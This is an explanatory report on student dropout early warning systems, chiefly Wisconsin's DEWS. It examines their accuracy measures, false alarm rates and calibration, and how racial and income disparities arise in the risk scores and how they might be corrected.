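# Student early warning systems: do risk predictions change outcomes, and would explanations help?

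## What is a student early warning system, and what must happen for it to help?

A student early warning system uses school records, such as attendance, discipline and grades, to flag pupils at risk of failing courses, dropping out or not graduating on time. It bases these predictions on what happened to past students. For example, if most sixth graders who missed seven weeks of school in earlier years never finished high school, a sixth grader who is missing that much now probably needs help, and the school can offer it years before the pupil would leave. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's flyer *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* compares the state's system to a car's "check engine" light, which signals that someone should take a closer look.

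Clausen and colleagues note in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* that the approach assumes dropping out is a gradual process that educators can spot early. Wisconsin's education agency made the same assumption. Most of the roughly 6,000 students who left the state's public schools each year without finishing did so in 11th or 12th grade, but the agency held that the typical signs appear in the middle grades.

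### From two city studies to half of US high schools

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces student early warning systems to public alarm over dropout rates in the early 2000s and to the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a federal law that led schools and districts to collect far more data on their students. Two studies published in 2007 then showed how such data could be used.

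One came from Chicago, where almost half of high school students were not graduating. Elaine Allensworth and John Easton studied ninth graders' grades, course failures and attendance. Dropping out has many causes, Allensworth said in a press release from the UChicago Consortium, which published the study, but "it is a predictable event". The head of the city's schools mailed a summary to the homes of about 30,000 incoming freshmen.

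The other study, *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path* (Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver, 2007), started three years earlier in a child's schooling. It followed nearly 13,000 Philadelphia sixth graders from 1996 to 2004. The researchers looked for warning signs that schools already recorded, and each sign had to pass two tests. About 75% or more of the pupils with the sign had to fail to graduate within a year of the normal date, and the sign had to identify at least about 10% of all future nongraduates. Attending 80% of the time or less, failing math, failing English and receiving an out-of-school suspension all passed. An unsatisfactory behavior mark fell slightly short on the first test, at 71%, but it identified half of all future nongraduates, so the researchers kept it and dropped suspensions, which mostly involved the same pupils. Fifth-grade test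 scores were poor predictors.

This work produced the "ABC" indicators of attendance, behavior and course performance, which spread quickly. Education Week (2011) reported that a growing number of states had data systems that flagged students who were off track. In the 2014–15 school year, the U.S. Department of Education surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,142 public high schools and found that 52% had an early warning system. The survey covered only high schools, though Perdomo and colleagues give the result as over half of US public schools. The survey also defined an early warning system as any system based on student data that identifies students at risk of dropping out, so a counselor's spreadsheet of absences could count as well as a statewide statistical model.

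### Fixed cut-offs and trained models

Most of the systems that grew out of the 2007 studies can be called indicator systems. They flag students by published cut-offs for attendance, behavior and course results. Researchers may have used a lot of statistics to choose the cut-offs, as they did in Philadelphia, but a teacher with an attendance register and a report card can then apply them by hand and see exactly why a student is on the list.

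With a trained model, a computer works out how much each piece of information should count. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, supervised learning. Developers give a program the records of past students along with what happened to them. The program makes predictions, measures how far off they are, and adjusts the weights it puts on the inputs to reduce the error. Developers then run the finished model on students whose outcomes aren't known yet. The model can pick up combinations of inputs that a short list of cut-offs would miss, and it can rank every student instead of sorting them into flagged and unflagged. But a teacher can no longer redo the calculation.

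Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, is the best-documented example of a trained model. The state launched it in 2012 and took its dashboards offline in October 2023. It covered over 225,000 students in grades six through nine, according to *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015). Each autumn it scored students using the previous year's records, so a new sixth grader's score came from fifth-grade data.

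The model used more than 40 inputs, which Perdomo and colleagues list in full. Some cover the student's attendance, state test scores in reading and math, disciplinary incidents, days of suspension, changes of school, and whether the student had ever repeated a grade. Others cover demographics, including race, gender, disability, English learner status and whether the family's income is low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. The rest describe the student's classmates, such as their average test scores and the percentage who are not White. The model did not use course grades, the C in the ABCs, which the state told schools to add from their own records.

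Wisconsin trained new models every year for each grade. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's documentation of the program code, the software tried about 30 algorithms suited to the data. It selected some for their accuracy relative to running time and others because they differed from one another, then pooled the selected models' predictions in an ensemble. The training data had to come from students old enough for their graduation outcomes to be known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 therefore used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so its predictions relied on patterns five to nine years old.

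What a school received was a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating on time, so a low score meant high risk. A student with a score of 60, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains, has data very similar to those of earlier students who graduated on schedule 60% of the time. Each score carried a margin of error, and the state compared both with a cut-off of 78.5:

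- high risk: the score plus the margin is below 78.5
- low risk: the score minus the margin is above 78.5
- moderate risk: the range around the score includes 78.5

For the vast majority of students the margin was about 3 points, so a score under about 75.5 meant high risk and one over about 81.5 meant low risk. Students too close to the cut-off for the model to place on either side were labeled "moderate". Only about 6% of students got this label, while 11% were labeled high risk. A student with a score of 74 was labeled high risk even though the student's predicted chance of graduating on time was roughly three in four, so the label did not mean that a student was likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues report that the agency chose the cut-off to balance the number of students in each category, and schools were free to set their own. Twice a year schools received a list of their students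 with color-coded labels, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

Next to the overall label, the DEWS dashboard rated each student separately on attendance, behavior, mobility and test results. Three of these ratings were plain indicators. For example, more than 20 days absent meant high risk for attendance, and more than one change of school meant high risk for mobility. The ratings did not explain how the trained model produced the overall label. The model also used demographics and the school, which had no ratings.

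### What "accurate" can mean

Evaluations of these systems report several measures of accuracy, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. The figures below show this, using the Philadelphia study's counts for 12,037 of the sixth graders and its final four flags (attendance, behavior marks, math and English).

| | Did not graduate | Graduated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more flags | 4,110 | 1,662 | 5,772 |
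| No flags | 2,765 | 3,500 | 6,265 |
| Total | 6,875 | 5,162 | 12,037 |

The flags caught 4,110 of the 6,875 students who did not graduate, or 60%. The false alarm share is the proportion of flagged students who graduated, which was 1,662 of 5,772, or 29%. The false positive rate is the proportion of graduates who had been flagged, which was 1,662 of 5,162, or 32%.

The false positive rate and the false alarm share are close here because more than half of these pupils did not graduate. (The researchers counted transfers out of the district as nongraduates, which raises that number somewhat.) When most students graduate, most flags can be false alarms even if the flags are fairly good. Suppose the same flags worked equally well in a state like Wisconsin, where about 90% of students graduate on time. Of 1,000 students, 100 would not graduate, and the flags would catch 60 of them. But the flags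 would also pick up 32% of the other 900, about 290 students. The false alarm share would rise from 29% to more than 80%, even though the false positive rate would still be 32%.

Calibration, which applies to scores and not to flags, is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If scores are well calibrated, about 90% of students with a predicted 90% chance of graduating will graduate. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks students. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen student who fails to graduate as riskier than a randomly chosen student who graduates. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Subtracting 20 points from every student's score would make the scores badly calibrated but wouldn't change the AUC. Calibration matters when a system uses a fixed cut-off, as Wisconsin's does, because scores that are too low put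 more students below it.

Under all of these measures, a flagged student who graduates because the school helped counts as a false alarm, so a system that worked very well would look less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk prediction ought to be a "self-negating" prophecy.

### From a prediction to a better outcome

WestEd (2025), a research organization that wants to extend early warning from students to whole schools, writes that the concept "has proven effective for identifying individual students at risk". That claim is about identification. A student benefits only if the prediction is correct, someone at the school sees it, that person understands it, they do something they would not otherwise have done, and their action works. Even if each of these five steps succeeded for 80% of the students who needed help, independently of the others, only about a third of those students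 would benefit.

Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, describe a similar chain, from data to reflection to remedial action to outcomes. Knowles had designed DEWS, and they acknowledge that the state controlled little of this chain. The agency could deliver the scores at almost no cost to schools, but it had no rewards, sanctions or earmarked money to make anyone use them. They write that the policy often had "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school", such as an administrator's desk. They also cite an unpublished study of Wisconsin principals which found that the link between DEWS and actual interventions was weaker than it could be.

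Accuracy figures are least informative about the fourth step, acting differently. If a counselor already knows that a boy who misses two days a week is in trouble, a correct red label adds nothing. DEWS did offer schools some new names. Clune and Knowles report that its lists and the schools' own lists did not always match, and that each included some students who were not on the other. This does not show whether the extra names led to extra help.

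Some designers have tried to build the later steps into the system itself. AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes an "early warning intervention and monitoring system", in which staff identify students who are off track, match them with suitable help and monitor their progress. Clune and Knowles list seven steps for the middle-grades version, starting with appointing a team that has time and authority. Most of the work is meeting, matching students with help and following up. In practice, schools seem to do less. Among high schools with a system in the federal survey of 2014–15, the most common responses to a flag were a meeting of teachers and administrators (85%), a meeting with parents (83%) and a written plan for the student (82%). Fewer assigned mandatory tutoring (61%) or an adult mentor (37%), and about half said their system was only sometimes or rarely coordinated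 with the school's other support programs.

### Three senses of "opaque"

Critics often call predictions like these opaque, which can mean three different things. The model may be too complex for anyone to follow how it reached a particular score, its owner may not disclose what goes into it, or nobody may have published how often it is wrong.

DEWS had some of each. The state published the code, but the ensembles were too complex for a teacher to work out from it why one pupil scored 74. The agency's flyer listed attendance, discipline, mobility and test results as inputs but left out demographics. Its dashboard guide mentioned "a combination of student demographic attributes" without saying which, so a counselor who read both would not have learned that race was among them. The flyer said that DEWS would identify more than six in ten of the students who would drop out or graduate late,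 and warned that not every student it identified would do so. It did not give the share of flagged students who would be false alarms, which is the number a counselor with a list of those students most needs.

Each problem has its own remedy. Publishing a list of inputs fixes the lack of disclosure, and publishing error rates helps staff judge how far to trust a label. Indicator systems need published error rates as much as trained models do, because staff can understand a cut-off of 20 absences without knowing how many students beyond it graduate anyway. Explanations, meaning information given with a score about why it is high or low, address complexity.

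In the chain from prediction to outcome, an explanation mainly helps with the third step, understanding. It may also help with the fourth by suggesting what to do. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* gives a hopeful example in which DEWS shows that a student is at high risk and has low attendance, so the school chooses a program that improves attendance. This works only if low attendance is part of what is holding the student back, and a model trained to predict cannot establish that. An explanation also can't make a counselor open the dashboard, and it can't provide a tutor if the school has none. It might help a counselor spot a wrong prediction, for example if they know that the absences behind a low score were due to a broken leg, but only if they look at the explanation and have time to check it.

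## How accurately do deployed systems identify students who will not graduate?

DEWS ranked Wisconsin's students fairly well by risk, but about 70% of the eighth graders it labeled high risk graduated on time, and about half of the students who did not graduate on time never got that label. Perdomo and colleagues found this by comparing the scores the system gave about 215,000 eighth graders while in use, in four cohorts starting in 2013–14, with those students' later outcomes. Many published accuracy figures for early warning systems come instead from running a model on old records, which can overstate how accurate the model will be in a school.

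### DEWS in use

DEWS scores had an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.86 estimated in the system's development paper, *Of Needles and Haystacks*. This means DEWS ranked about 20% of pairs of a graduate and a nongraduate in the wrong order, compared with the 14% its designer had expected. Possible reasons are the age of the training data and schools successfully helping some of the students DEWS flagged. The AUC alone can't show how much either mattered.

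Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. So a student with the high-risk label was about ten times as likely as one with the low-risk label to miss on-time graduation. Suppose 1,000 eighth graders receive labels in the state's usual proportions:

| Label | Students | Graduate on time | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
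| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

The high-risk list holds 33 of the 68 students who will not graduate on time, or 49%. Another 25 have the low-risk label, because even a 3% failure rate adds up in such a large group. (The numbers are approximate. They imply that 93% of students graduate on time, a little above the statewide rate of around 90%, perhaps because the label proportions cover every grade DEWS scored and the graduation rates cover only eighth graders.)

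A school could identify more of these students by also acting on the moderate-risk label. It would then reach 43 of the 68, or 63%, but 127 of the 170 students on its list would be false alarms. Knowles (2013), in *Developing a Statewide Early Warning System*, said that early versions could identify more than 60% of future dropouts and late graduates by the end of seventh grade. In this example, DEWS passes 60% only with both labels combined, and the state advised schools to look at moderate-risk students after dealing with the high-risk ones.

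The Markup reported in 2023 that DEWS was "wrong nearly three quarters of the time" when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This is compatible with Perdomo and colleagues' description of DEWS as a system that "accurately sorts" students. The Markup's figure is a false alarm share from a validation test that the state ran in 2021. Perdomo and colleagues, who used other cohorts and followed up the labels themselves, found a false alarm share of about 70% for the high-risk label. Both shares are high mainly because so few students in Wisconsin fail to graduate. The false positive rate in the example is only 8%.

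The share of all predictions that are correct is even less informative. If the high-risk label counts as a prediction that a student will not graduate on time, and the other two labels as predictions that the student will, DEWS was right about 888 of the 1,000 students. A system that predicted that everyone would graduate on time would be right about 932 of them, but it would not flag any students for help.

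DEWS scores were also too pessimistic, especially for students with low scores. The error was small near the cut-off, where students labeled moderate risk mostly had scores between about 75 and 82, and 83% of them graduated on time. But Perdomo and colleagues' charts show groups of students who scored only about 35 or 60, depending on their race, and graduated about 80% of the time. A counselor who took the scores literally, as the state invited schools to do in its guide, would have thought many of these students were in much more trouble than they were.

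Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration "benign" because students with higher scores still graduated at higher rates, and schools are supposed to start with the lowest scores and work up. I agree for schools that use only the ranking, but the miscalibration can mislead a school that reads the scores as probabilities, for example to decide whether a student with a score of 40 needs to move to an alternative program.

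### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Any system can catch more future nongraduates by flagging more students, but it will also raise more false alarms. The designers of DEWS said they were willing to accept 25 false alarms for every dropout they caught. If that limit is an average over the whole list, it would let Wisconsin flag every student. Flagging all 1,000 students in the example would catch all 68 nongraduates and raise 932 false alarms, which is fewer than 14 for each nongraduate.

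The ratio makes more sense as a rule for deciding whether to add one more student to the list. It then implies flagging anyone whose chance of not graduating is at least 1 in 26, or about 4%. Wisconsin's cut-off of 78.5 was much stricter. That score means a predicted 21.5% chance of not graduating on time, so if the scores were well calibrated, flagging students right at the cut-off would produce between three and four false alarms for each correct flag.

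Whether 25 to 1 is reasonable depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a ten-minute conversation, a counselor spends a little over four hours on 26 students to reach one who would otherwise not graduate. That seems worthwhile even if the conversation usually achieves nothing. If it leads to a year of tutoring at, say, $1,500 per student, the school spends $39,000 to reach that one student, and the tutoring may not work. The other 25 may learn something too, but a school doesn't need a dropout prediction to choose students for a general tutoring program. The ratio is also harder to defend if the label does harm, for instance by lowering what teachers expect of a student.

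Places in support programs are usually limited too, so a false alarm can take one from a student who needed it. The average US school counselor is responsible for 430 students, according to *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019). If those students were labeled in the same proportions as in the Wisconsin example, about 47 would be labeled high-risk, of whom 14 would not graduate on time. Another 15 students without that label would also not graduate on time. A counselor with time for 20 students needs to know how many of the 20 ranked riskiest really need help. The paper therefore reports how many of the riskiest 10% of students go on to have a bad outcome. It takes this measure from *Who, When, and Why* (Aguiar, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2015), which ranked about 11,000 students in one US district by risk.

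Montana's model for schools is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It flags students as "at risk" when their predicted chance of dropping out is above 15%, and as "extremely at risk" at 35% or more. If the scores are well calibrated, flagging students just above the lower threshold would produce nearly six false alarms for every dropout, and flagging those just above the upper one would produce nearly two.

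Principals in schools that used the system heavily told Clausen and colleagues that the at-risk group contained many false positives, while students in the extreme group almost certainly needed intense support to graduate. The principals were more certain about the extreme group than the model's predictions justify, since a student with a 35% chance of dropping out will probably stay. Two thresholds still let a school match the amount of help to the risk, with a check-in for the larger at-risk group and a mentor for the smaller extreme group.

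### Better figures from other models

Christie and colleagues work for Infinite Campus, a company that sells the software in which many schools keep their student records, and the accuracy they report for its model is much higher than that of DEWS. The model uses about 70 inputs for each of two school years, including course grades, and updates its scores daily for students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers tested it on about 3.2 million student-years (one student's records for one school year) that they had kept out of training. The AUC was 0.941 overall and 0.921 for eighth graders. When they flagged the riskiest 16% of students, 72% of those flagged had a bad outcome, and the flags caught 72% of all the students who had one. (The two figures match because about 16% of students had a bad outcome.)

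Part of the advantage comes from the company predicting a more common outcome, which included being held back a grade or expelled as well as dropping out. If its flags worked equally well on the 1,000 Wisconsin students, they would catch 49 of the 68 nongraduates and raise about 50 false alarms. The share of flags that were false alarms would then rise from 28% to about 50%, but the list would still be much better than the one DEWS produced.

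But schools should probably expect lower accuracy in practice. The test counted bad outcomes in the same year as the records, so the model could use a full year of failing grades to predict that a student would be held back that June. A counselor who opens the software in October sees a score based on a few weeks of the current year and all of the previous one. The test also left out students whose final outcome the company did not know, such as those who moved to a school outside its system, and changing schools is a warning sign. Finally, the researchers split students at random, so they trained and tested the model on the same years, while a deployed model has to make predictions about later students.

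Perdomo and colleagues trained a new model on 80% of the eighth graders in their Wisconsin data and tested it on the other 20%. Of the 11% of test students it rated riskiest, 61% graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of the students DEWS had labeled high-risk. A list of 110 students would have included 43 future nongraduates instead of 33. The new model used a different algorithm and some extra data about school districts, which may explain part of the gain. It was also trained on other students in the same cohorts, which DEWS could never be.

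A fairer test on old records is to train the model on one year and check it on the next. *Predicting School Dropout with Administrative Data* (Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues, 2017) did this in Honduras, where 37% of sixth graders left school before seventh grade. The model was a simple linear regression using the student's age, sex and school, along with local conditions such as poverty and the murder rate. On the data used to build them, the models for Honduras and Guatemala both identified about 80% of the students who left, with a false positive rate of about 20%. In the next-year test, the Honduran model identified 76% with a false positive rate of 16%, so it was about as accurate on new data. Its task was easier than that of DEWS because it predicted only one year ahead.

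At Honduras's dropout rate, these results mean that about a quarter of flagged students are false alarms. With the same hit rate and false positive rate in the Wisconsin example, the model would correctly flag 52 nongraduates and wrongly flag 148 graduates, so its flags too would be wrong nearly three quarters of the time.

Researchers continue to publish new models, but few studies check the predictions that schools actually received. *A Better Cold-Start for Early Prediction of Student At-Risk* averages models from several districts to make predictions for a district with little usable history of its own, with accuracy comparable to earlier published models. This is useful for a small district starting out, but this result also comes from past records. Clausen and colleagues' January 2026 study examines a deployed system, Montana's, but focuses on how schools used the scores and whether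 graduation rates changed.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach*, report a 15% improvement in accuracy over traditional methods from a model based on sudden changes in grades and behavior. They used the past records of 1,721 students at one Hong Kong secondary school, of whom 210 dropped out within the following year. Because dropouts were a minority, the researchers generated artificial records of at-risk students to balance the data, and used the balanced data for their analyses. Balancing can help a model learn, but only about 12% of the real students dropped out, so accuracy on balanced data is a poor guide to how many false alarms a teacher would see.

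### What trained models add to simple indicators

*Of Needles and Haystacks* justifies the complexity of DEWS by arguing that many indicators used elsewhere strike a poor balance between correct flags and false alarms. This is certainly true of some indicators. Adelman and colleagues describe a 2013 review by Alex Bowers and others, which found that several single warning signs caught over 80% of dropouts but also flagged more than half of the students who graduated. The best methods in that review, which followed each student's results over time, caught 80% to 90% of dropouts with false positive rates of 10% to 20%, but they needed more data and expertise than most school systems have.

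Good simple indicators are harder to outperform. Chicago's indicator classifies ninth graders as on track if they have earned enough credits to move up a grade and have no more than one semester F in a core course. It identifies 75% of eventual dropouts with a false positive rate of 16%, according to Adelman and colleagues. *Dropouts Finding the Needles in the Haystack*, published by the educators' association ASCD, describes a district where 23% of ninth graders had at least one of three risk factors. That group included 84% of the students who dropped out in ninth grade.

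The table compares these results with those of the trained models. The last column applies each system's hit rate and false positive rate to the Wisconsin example, where 68 of 1,000 students do not graduate on time, so that differences in dropout rates don't distort the comparison.

| System | Outcome | Caught | False positive rate | False alarm share at Wisconsin's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEWS, high risk | No on-time graduation, from grade 8 | 49% | 8% | 70% |
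| DEWS, high or moderate risk | Same | 63% | 14% | 75% |
| Infinite Campus, riskiest 16% | Dropout, grade repetition or expulsion, from grades 6–12 | 72% | 5% | 50% |
| Honduras regression | Leaving school after grade 6 | 76% | 16% | 74% |
| Chicago on-track indicator | Dropout, from grade 9 | 75% | 16% | 75% |
| Three risk factors | Dropout during grade 9 | 84% | 19% | 76% |

Only the DEWS rows describe labels from a system in use. They also have the lowest figures for students caught, although DEWS's task was harder than that of the two indicators. DEWS made its predictions before high school and without course grades, while Chicago's indicator uses ninth-grade results and the three risk factors predict something that happens the same year. Both indicators use information from closer to the outcome, which makes prediction easier but leaves schools less time to act.

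The algorithm seems to matter less than the data and the timing. Adelman and colleagues note that even in Wisconsin's own development tests, ordinary logistic regression did very well compared with more complex methods. Infinite Campus trained a model on academic records alone, which had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.941 for the full model on the same students. Adding attendance, behavior and other data reduced the share of pairs of students ranked in the wrong order from 8.6% to 5.9%, which is a real improvement, but most of the predictive power was already in the academic records.

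Knowles, in *On Early Warning Systems in Education*, complains that most research measures how accurate a model is and neglects how accurate it needs to be. He points to a Chicago report which found that eighth-grade averages and attendance were enough to predict well which students would be on track in high school. His own comparison, in *Of Needles and Haystacks*, plots Wisconsin's models against indicators from published studies. Those studies covered other students in other places, so the comparison does not settle what DEWS added. A state could find out more directly by flagging the same number of students in one past class with the model and with a simple rule, then counting how many on each list did not graduate.

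## Do the errors and labels fall harder on some groups of students?

Among students who went on to graduate, DEWS seems to have wrongly flagged Black and Hispanic students much more often than White students. It also ranked White students ahead of other students who were just as likely to miss on-time graduation. The wrong flags matter more if a label does harm, for instance by lowering teachers' expectations, while the ranking matters more if a label brings help.

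### Two findings from Wisconsin that seem to conflict

In 2021 Wisconsin's education agency analyzed DEWS for racial equity. According to its slides, which The Markup reported on in 2023, the "false alarm rate" was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. These gaps make the system look too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic students.

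Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were in fact more pessimistic about White students. Among students who actually graduated on time 80% of the time, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students had scores of about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores and worked up would reach the White students first, although both groups were at the same risk. The pattern held across the whole range of scores. DEWS similarly put students without disabilities ahead of equally at-risk students with disabilities, and better-off students ahead of equally at-risk students from low-income families. ("Non-White" here covers everyone the state did not record as White, including Asian students, so the gap for Black students alone could be larger or smaller.)

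In another reported comparison, 92% of white students with a score of 63 graduated on time, but only 81% of students of color with a score of 68 did. The students of color were more than twice as likely not to graduate on time, yet their higher score put them further down the list.

Both findings can be true at once. The table below uses Wisconsin's 2019–20 graduation rates (about 94% for White students and 75% for Black students) and invented numbers of flags.

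| | 1,000 White students | 1,000 Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, graduate | 94 | 390 |
| Flagged, do not graduate | 26 | 210 |
| Not flagged, graduate | 846 | 360 |
| Not flagged, do not graduate | 34 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 52% |
| False alarm share | 78% | 65% |

Among students who graduate, the system flags 52% of Black students and 10% of White students; these are its false positive rates. Yet a flag on a Black student is more likely to be correct, since 65% of flagged Black students graduate, compared with 78% of flagged White students. The false positive rate is much higher for Black students mainly because the system flags 600 of them and only 120 White students.

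Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce a gap like this. Suppose a model gives every student either a 60% or a 90% chance of graduating, these predictions are accurate in every group, and a school flags the students at 60%. If 50 of 1,000 students in one group are at 60%, the school wrongly flags 30 of that group's 885 graduates, or 3%. If 400 of 1,000 students in another group are at 60%, it wrongly flags 240 of 780 graduates, or 31%. The false positive rate is about nine times as high in the second group, even though students with the same score have the same risk in both groups.

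The state's slides give neither the underlying rates nor the cut-off, so it is uncertain which measure the 42 points refer to, but it is probably the false positive rate. A gap that large in the false alarm share would be hard to reconcile with the state's validation test from the same year, which found that nearly three quarters of all flags were wrong. About 75% of Black students graduate on time, so flagging Black students at random would give a false alarm share of 75%, and a model that works at all should do better. The share for White students would then have to be below 33%, and the share for all students could hardly be close to three quarters. A 42-point gap in false positive rates does not conflict with the test result.

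### College models show the same reversal

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found a similar conflict in Virginia's community colleges. They used the colleges' records to build two models, one predicting whether a student would pass a course with at least a C and the other whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither used race. Judged by error rates, the models seemed to underestimate Black students, as most earlier studies of college models had found. But among students with similar scores on the course model, Black students passed less often than White students. If a college had offered help to the 30% of students with the lowest scores, 47.2% of the selected Black students would have passed without it, compared with 53.8% of the selected White students.

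To measure the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated a correction. They took the students a college would select and swapped out the White student with the highest score for the unselected Black student with the lowest score. They repeated this until the selected students of both races succeeded at the same rate. For a program that served the riskiest 10%, the correction raised the share of Black students selected from 14.1% to 17.3%.

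This method can overstate the bias because, even with perfectly calibrated scores, the selected Black students might have lower scores on average than the selected White students, and the researchers would keep swapping. But White students also did better than Black students within narrow bands of scores, which this flaw can't explain, so at least part of the gap is real. In the degree model, the gap was nearly four times as large for a program serving the bottom tenth of students as for one serving the bottom half. A college could therefore find little bias in its scores overall and still have serious bias among the few students it can help. The journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), also concludes that the bias would matter if colleges used either model to target support.

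*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) gives error rates for more groups. The researchers trained models to predict who would finish a bachelor's degree, using a national survey of students who were in 10th grade in 2002 and later attended four-year colleges. These were research models, and the data are old. The table shows both kinds of error for one model.

| | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Nongraduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
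|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

If a college used these predictions to decide whom to admit, the first column would matter most, because capable Black and Hispanic applicants would lose places more often. The second column would matter more for offering tutoring, because the offer would reach 67% of the Black students who were not going to finish, but only 35% of the White students and 27% of the Asian students. A summary from the American Educational Research Association, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, also distinguishes denying admission from giving extra support.

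Early warning systems are supposed to work like the tutoring offer. A higher false positive rate among Black students therefore mostly wastes the school's time, unless the label itself does harm. The most serious error is passing over a student who needs help, so Perdomo and colleagues' finding is more worrying than the 42 points if schools follow the ranking and the help works.

### Why scores fit some groups worse

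Differences in graduation rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates, but they do not explain why students from different groups with the same score have different chances of graduating. That must happen because the model lacks a factor that differs between the groups or gives the wrong weight to one it includes.

Bird and colleagues tested several explanations for the gaps between Black and White students. One was that Black students made up too little of the training data, so the model mostly learned what predicts success for White students. But when the researchers cut the number of other students to match the number of Black students, the gaps did not consistently shrink. Another explanation was that Black and White students chose different courses and programs. Separate models for the most popular courses and programs generally did no better at shrinking the gaps.

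Missing information explained part of the gap. The gap was more than twice as large among first-time students, who had no college grades yet, as among returning students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. But even with everything in the colleges' records, the models usually fit Black students' results less well. The researchers suggest adding data from high school transcripts or surveys of new students.

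In *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the records of about 33,000 students at the University of California, Irvine, and found that college grades predicted dropout better for students from traditionally disadvantaged backgrounds than for their peers. A model that gives grades the same weight for everyone will therefore tend to misjudge both groups. Demographics and high school results were among the most useful inputs when students enrolled, but college performance soon became more useful. This may be relevant to DEWS, which had no course grades.

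Race can also matter less than how recently a student arrived in the country. Clausen and colleagues mention research in which warning indicators predicted less well for newly arrived English learners. These students have few past records on which to base a prediction.

### What leaving out race and income fixes

DEWS used race and family income as inputs. Todd Feathers, who reported The Markup's investigation, said in an interview with PBS Wisconsin (*Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, 2023) that some researchers defend using race because it makes predictions more accurate. He added that, according to a growing body of work, the small gain in accuracy is not worth building past discrimination into the model.

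Montana made the opposite choice and left race, free or reduced-price lunch status, disability and English learner status out of its model, which relies on attendance, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and changes of school. Clausen and colleagues say that the system therefore predicts risk "independent of demographics", but this is true only in the sense that two students with identical records get identical scores. If a school suspends Black or Native American students more readily for the same behavior, those students will still get higher risk scores.

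When a model leaves out race, the state no longer tells a school that a student is at higher risk because the student is Black, and scores are easier to justify to parents. But other inputs can stand in for race. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* names income, school district and neighborhood. In Wisconsin, where most Black and Hispanic students live in the larger urban districts, removing each student's own race from DEWS would still have left the percentage of non-White classmates, among other clues to the student's race.

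Several studies have compared models with and without this information:

- Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, removed gender, minority status, first-generation status and financial need from models for a large US university. For students on campus, accuracy was 83.9% either way. Gaps in error rates between groups did not change significantly.
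- Bird and colleagues added race to their Virginia models. In the course model, this reduced the bias against Black students who needed help. In the degree model, it increased the bias slightly, and training separate models for Black and White students usually made it much worse.
- Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, removed one sensitive input from each of four models. Results improved somewhat in two cases and stayed the same in a third. In the fourth, a model for offering mental health support to people at risk of jail, removing race made the results slightly less fair.

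These results undermine the argument that a model needs race to be accurate, at least where it has good academic records, but they don't support a general rule for or against using race. Wisconsin's model might have lost more accuracy without race, because the state's graduation gap between White and Black students was about 19 percentage points. At the university that Yu and colleagues studied, the dropout rate for on-campus minority students was only about 3 percentage points higher than for others, and the researchers say attributes such as race might matter more where inequality is greater.

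The researchers recommend keeping the attributes, mainly because of a small change in the rankings. Adding the attributes moved first-generation students on campus down the risk list by an average of 62 places out of about 14,000, and moved other students up by 27. The researchers consider this fairer because first-generation students drop out more often and the model now rates them as slightly less risky. But if the university helps the students at the top of the list, the change takes help away from first-generation students. That is an improvement only if the earlier model overstated their risk.

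Without race as an input, the Virginia course model overestimated how well Black students would do, so they would have lost places in a support program. They did worse than their records alone would predict, perhaps because of obstacles that the records did not capture. But including race does not guarantee well-calibrated scores. DEWS had data on race, disability and income, and the calibration of its scores still differed by all three.

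### Other ways to reduce the gaps

The state could correct the scores after training by looking up how often past students in each group graduated at each score, then replacing the score with that rate. A White student's 35 and a non-White student's 60 would then both become about 80, putting the two students at the same place on the list. Perdomo and colleagues recommend that institutions fix such disparities when they train their models, and point to more sophisticated methods. Any correction of this kind requires data on each student's group, so a state that refuses to use race at all can't make it for race.

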